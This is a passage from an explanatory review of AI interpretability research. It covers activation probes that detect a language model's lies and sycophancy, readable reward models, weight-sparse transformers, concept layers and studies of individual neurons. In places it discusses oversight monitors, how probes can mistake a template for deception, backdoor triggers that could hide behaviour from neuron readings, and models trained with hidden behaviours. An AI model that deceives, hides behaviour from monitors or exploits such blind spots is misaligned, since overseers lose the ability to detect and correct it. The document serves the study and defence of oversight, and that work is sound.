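Deception is harder to detect than harmful requests, partly because overseers may have very few confirmed examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognise dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B using one to ten such answers. For the best probes, adding 340 honest answers raised the AUC by 0.055 on average compared with using equal numbers of honest and dishonest answers. In a separate test on spam, probes on larger models generally needed fewer examples.

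These results favour simple probes. A polynomial with 1.4 million parameters could easily overfit a few examples of lies. Oldfield and colleagues have not tried small training sets, but they expect to need stronger protection against overfitting there.

Even when a classifier detects every lie, it can be unclear what it has learned to recognise. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography also detected lies about science and history with an AUC of 1.000, and training on the other subjects worked just as well. But the lies followed a common template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template instead of the deception.

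*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a more striking example. If a language model answers truthfully throughout the training data, a probe cannot learn to distinguish "this statement is true" from "the model is about to give this answer", because the two labels always agree. Probes trained only on examples where the model complied had an AUC near zero on later tests, meaning they ranked almost every pair of cases in the wrong order. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive examples reached an AUC of 1.000.

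This is the same ambiguity as in the game where the coin is always on the right, but here reading the rule does not resolve it, because the weights of a linear probe on anonymous activations don't show which of the two meanings the probe has learned. The only way to tell is to find examples where the two meanings differ.

Giving classifiers more meaningful inputs may help. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) records a language model's activations while it plays different characters, and uses them to define a few axes. Probes for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) transferred better between datasets when they used these axes instead of raw activations. A few role-based axes should also be easier to study than thousands of activations, though each one blends several roles.

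### Readable reward models

A reward model is a different sort of classifier. It scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers, using the formula

P(answer A is better than answer B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If the reward model favours the wrong thing, so may the language model trained on it, which is a good reason to want to read it.

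Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, compute the reward score as a weighted sum of autoencoder features. Their version based on Llama-3-8B has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions. One feature, for calculations and programming, has a weight of +0.0008, so an auditor can ask whether answers earn a higher score just for looking technical. The researchers also changed the weights of some safety features, which shifted scores on the target dataset but had little effect on another dataset. They report better performance than conventional reward models.

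However, training on the preference data also changed the language-model layers that feed the autoencoder. Like the encoder in the material-deformation example, those layers may account for much of the result, and they are as opaque as before.

A different design, from *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), divides the scoring among five experts, each a linear probe on the activations of an existing reward model. A small network called a router sets the weight of each expert's score for each prompt. In the conventional version, the router spreads the weight almost evenly and the experts end up much alike. The researchers added penalties that push the router to concentrate the weight on a few experts per prompt and push the experts to give different scores from one another.

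The researchers trained both versions on questions about academic subjects, professional matters, cooking and fiction, without category labels. With the penalties, 84.8% of the prompts that most strongly activated an expert belonged to its main category, compared with 60.8% in the conventional version. For a question about when to crush garlic, for instance, the cooking expert received 88% of the weight. The penalties also lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%, slightly below the 70.7% of a reward model with no experts.

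The clearer division also made it easier to adapt the router to a new user's preferences. With 50 examples, accuracy rose by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for the conventional version.

But these experts are readable only in a limited sense. An auditor can tell which expert is scoring an answer about garlic, and can check whether it scores answers to cooking questions well. Each expert is a weighted sum of unnamed activations, so the auditor cannot tell why it scores one answer higher than another. *reward-lens* (2026) tries to answer that question for ordinary reward models, with software that traces how much each component of a finished model contributes to its score.

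## Networks trained by gradient descent that have readable parts

A monitor's readable formula does little to help an auditor who cannot name the activations in it. In 2025 and 2026, several groups reported that parts of language models can be named even when the model was not grown unit by unit. Researchers at OpenAI forced almost all of a model's weights to zero. Guide Labs inserted a layer of labelled concepts just before the output. Researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that the neurons of ordinary models are already mostly readable. If gradient descent can produce readable units in a language model, the case for constructive methods has to rest on something other than the readability of their units.

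### Training with almost every weight at zero

A neuron (one node in an MLP layer) usually has a weight for every number it receives, so thousands of activations can each influence it a little. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, allowing each neuron only a few connections. After every step of gradient descent, they kept the largest weights in each table and set the others to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. As in a constructive method, the structure is learned from the data, but by removing connections instead of adding them. This method keeps the connections with the largest weights, whereas GMDH's external criterion would keep those that lower held-out error.

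The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can do the task without the rest:

1. Put a switch on every node. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input.
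2. Use gradient descent to set the switches, penalising both errors on the task and the number of nodes left on.
3. Count the edges that remain. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Freezing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so the model relies on them for that task.

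The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and nine edges. When the model reads the opening mark, one neuron in the first MLP layer detects that the token is a quotation mark, and a second registers which kind. To close the quotation, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier tokens) finds a token that activated the first neuron and copies the second neuron's signal from it.

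| Earlier token | Detector | Type signal | Effect when copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double mark | Positive | Positive | Model closes with a double mark |
| Single mark | Positive | Negative | Model closes with a single mark |
| Anything else | Near zero | Not relevant | Attention head mostly ignores it |

The four main components of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text. Someone who has read the circuit therefore understands how the model closes quotations, but not everything those components do.

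Another circuit, which determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, gives better evidence that reading can help an overseer. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and adds the second bracket if the average is high enough. A reader who knows this can predict that the model will leave out the second bracket in a very long list, because the opening brackets make up a smaller share of the text and the average falls. Gao and colleagues found that it did, and that dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Reading the model let people predict its behavior on new inputs, which is what overseers want, although the readers here were the researchers themselves.

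Each of these circuits took a researcher about a day to read, and the researchers chose them because they looked simple. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217.

### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. In *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this "a terrible cost". He describes having to train a new model as a downside the team accepts to get clean circuits.

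Size is another difficulty. Making a model wider without changing the number of nonzero weights improved both its loss and its circuits. But Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge a year later. An 8-billion-parameter language model, small by current standards, has hundreds of times as many weights.

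Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the leading models. They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones, perhaps on one narrow subject such as deception. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple translators that converted each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the wrong mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect.

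A small circuit can also misrepresent the model. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits were usually smaller than a dense model's. Drori then searched for a circuit that performed an absurd task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten. The search had evidently assembled a mechanism that the model does not use.

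In a more realistic test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The prompts used to search for circuits always paired names of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The whole model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the first. But many of the circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on these same-gender prompts, so an auditor who read one of them would have learned a rule that the model does not follow.

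Drori blames the circuit search rather than the sparse training. Drori's version also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, which may have made the problem worse. But using the average gave circuits of about 100 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she".

### Descriptions of single weights, written by an AI

An auditor can avoid this problem by studying the weights of the whole model instead of a circuit cut out of it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had an AI write a description of when each weight matters. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models and tested each one as follows:

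1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a sample of text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those places to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which writes 100 short Python functions to identify them. For one weight, the function checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".
3. Keep the function with the best score.
4. Score that function again on new text.

The score compares the model's loss under different conditions. Let L₀ be the loss of the intact model, L₁ the loss with the weight at zero everywhere, and L_f the loss with the weight active only where the function f says it matters. Then

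recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410, and restoring it only where f applies brings the loss back to 2.3401. The function then recovers 90% of the effect. A function that applied everywhere would recover all of it, so the researchers also restore the weight only where f does not apply. If this recovers 20%, the score is 80%, the lower of 90% and 100% − 20%. A description passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text.

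The table shows the percentage of sampled weights that passed. The strictest test uses ten new samples of text and requires a weight's average score to reliably meet the threshold.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse story model (Drori) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense story model (Drori) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
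| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which lies between the last two columns. A conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, consistent with the test on one new sample. Sparse models did much better than dense ones at every level of strictness. Weights with a large effect on the loss were also easier to describe, and about a quarter of these weights in the sparse models passed the strictest test.

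In GMDH, the builder leaves out a unit that fails on held-out data, but here a weight whose description fails stays in the model and continues to affect the output. By the strictest test, 85% of the nonzero weights sampled from the code model have no reliable description.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use held-out data more carefully than GMDH, which scores every layer on the same records. The best of 100 descriptions can score well partly by luck, and testing it on new text helps show whether it did. The pass rate for Pythia fell by more than half on one new sample, while the rate for the sparse code model hardly changed.

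The pass rate also depends on which language model writes the descriptions. Switching models changed it by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger models producing higher rates. Most descriptions checked only for a particular token or its immediate neighbours. One weight in the quotation circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use the previous eight. Some weights that failed may therefore have a simple role that functions checking so few tokens cannot express.

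Even a description that passes covers only when a weight matters, not what it does, and it has been checked only on text from the same source. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that if the zeros count as readable, the great majority of a sparse model's parameters are readable. A zero helps a reader by ruling out a connection, but all of the model's behaviour comes from the nonzero weights.

### A layer of concepts before the output

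The readable part of Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is in one place. Its developers, Madsen and colleagues, used software to extract hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, then merged the tags into just over 33,000 concepts. They trained another model to label more than a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. Steerling then learned to predict both these labels and missing words.

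Steerling's concept layer sits between the transformer's last list of numbers, h, and the table of weights that scores every token. In outline, it replaces h with

Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ + u

where cᵢ is the strength of concept i, vᵢ is a list of numbers that represents the concept, and u is a remainder for whatever the concepts miss. If W_y is the row of the output table for token y, the token's score is

Σᵢ cᵢ(vᵢ · W_y) + u · W_y

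Each concept therefore makes an exact contribution to each token's score, much as each curve does in an additive model. An auditor can see how much a medical concept raised the score of the word "dose", and can reduce cᵢ to see what the model would write without that concept, so the layer passes the causal test for explanations inside a model.

To measure the penalty for adding the concept layer, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of compute. They tested models that write text from left to right and models that fill in masked words, as Steerling does. The layer slightly shifted the scaling exponents, which relate the best model size and amount of text to the available compute. The size of the shift was fixed for each type of model. The developers conclude that the penalty for readability is fixed and does not grow with scale. Larger models also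 predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder.

Fits to the small models predicted Steerling's loss to within 0.11, or about 12% in perplexity, so a modest performance penalty at 8 billion parameters could have gone unnoticed. The benchmark gap of about 10% between Steerling and similar-sized models is harder to interpret, because it combines the effects of the concept layer, the unusual way of generating text and training with much less compute. The gap is small enough, though, to rule out a severe loss of ability.

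The concept layer contains only 4% of Steerling's parameters. Nearly all the rest belong to the transformer beneath it, which is as opaque as any other. The auditor who sees a medical concept raise the score of "dose" does not know why the transformer activated that concept, or whether it would do so for a slightly different question. In the coin game, a concept layer might show only "right", whichever rule the network had learned. As with the material-deformation formula that relied on an encoder, most of the computation happens before the readable step.

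### Whether ordinary neurons were readable all along

Most interpretability researchers had given up on reading neurons one by one. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons represents several unrelated concepts in the same neuron. The best-known example of such a neuron, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cats and cars. In 2023, an OpenAI project found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

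Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at Goodfire, reversed this view in October 2026. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, have one main job. A pole is either a neuron's positive activations or its negative ones. Another 7% of poles have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

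Part of the evidence comes from watching neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version.

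Cammarata calls the 90% figure a rough pointer, because it depends on how many weak activations the reader counts and on what counts as one job. A stricter reader would get a lower figure. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so even the 2% to 4% is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire followed with more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, in which each token passes through only some of the neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those neurons raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Another model could use the description to tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. Replacing a removed neuron's strong activations with ones guessed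 from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

The 95% comes from a fairly easy test, because the alternative was random text. Random passages rarely mention Colorado, so a judge who knows only that a neuron has something to do with Colorado will usually be right. Passages about neighbouring states would have been a harder test.

Anthropic's work looks at what neurons do to the output, not just what activates them. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds its activation a times a fixed list of numbers w, so the layer's output is

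Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ

and a reader can find out which words a neuron promotes by studying w. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used this approach to answer three old objections:

- **Mixed meanings.** A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- **Changing meanings.** When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.
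- **Scattered facts.** Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name "John" for seemingly unrelated inputs about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's descriptions of weights could miss a weight's purpose in the same way.

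*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. If so, auditors may not need to train and trust a separate autoencoder to get named parts.

### Objections to the neuron findings

A network can be hard to read even when its neurons are readable. The post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Tracing a single prediction therefore means reading more neurons in a larger model, even if each neuron is clearer.

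A small average rise in loss can also hide a rare failure. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a writer called testingthewaters points out that the results depend on which prompts the researchers use, while safety research is largely about unexpected situations. A neuron that seems to do one thing on ordinary web text might do something else when someone supplies a secret trigger.

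*Media Monitor* reports sharply divided reactions to Cammarata's essay. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% do not necessarily conflict, because naming what a neuron responds to is a small part of explaining how millions of neurons work together.

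Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of models by breaking them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. This includes monitoring activations for misbehaviour and investigating its causes. Such work is increasingly needed because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning.

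In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions and by what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text without labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than trained classifiers. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into a model.

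### What a grown model would still offer

If Cammarata is right that almost every neuron has a short, accurate description, overseers would have readable units in the most capable models, something no constructive method can offer. They would still have to understand how the units work together, because the descriptions would not cover attention or explain how the neurons interact. Reading one description for each of Qwen3-32B's 3.3 million poles, at ten seconds each, would take about 9,100 hours, or four and a half years of full-time work. That is nearly four times as long as looking at every curve in the small KAN language model.

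A grown model has an advantage here because its units need no descriptions. Its formula fully defines a quadratic in age and blood pressure, whereas the description of a neuron is a hypothesis that may fail on new text. The builder can also restrict a grown model in advance. For example, an explainable boosting machine with no joint term for age and postcode cannot combine them, except through related variables. Nobody can get a similar guarantee for a finished language model by reading its neurons, because any neuron might combine the two in an untested situation.

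These advantages matter most where the inputs have names and a readable model is about as accurate as an opaque one, as in many credit and medical tasks. For language, it is more realistic to construct a small monitor that takes described neurons as inputs. A builder could start from the neurons that Shone and Dunlap used as detectors, add products of them one at a time, and keep each product only if it helped the monitor catch more harmful text from a source not used in fitting. The monitor would have a short formula and named inputs, which the polynomials on raw activations lacked. The names would still need checking, as the names of autoencoder features do.
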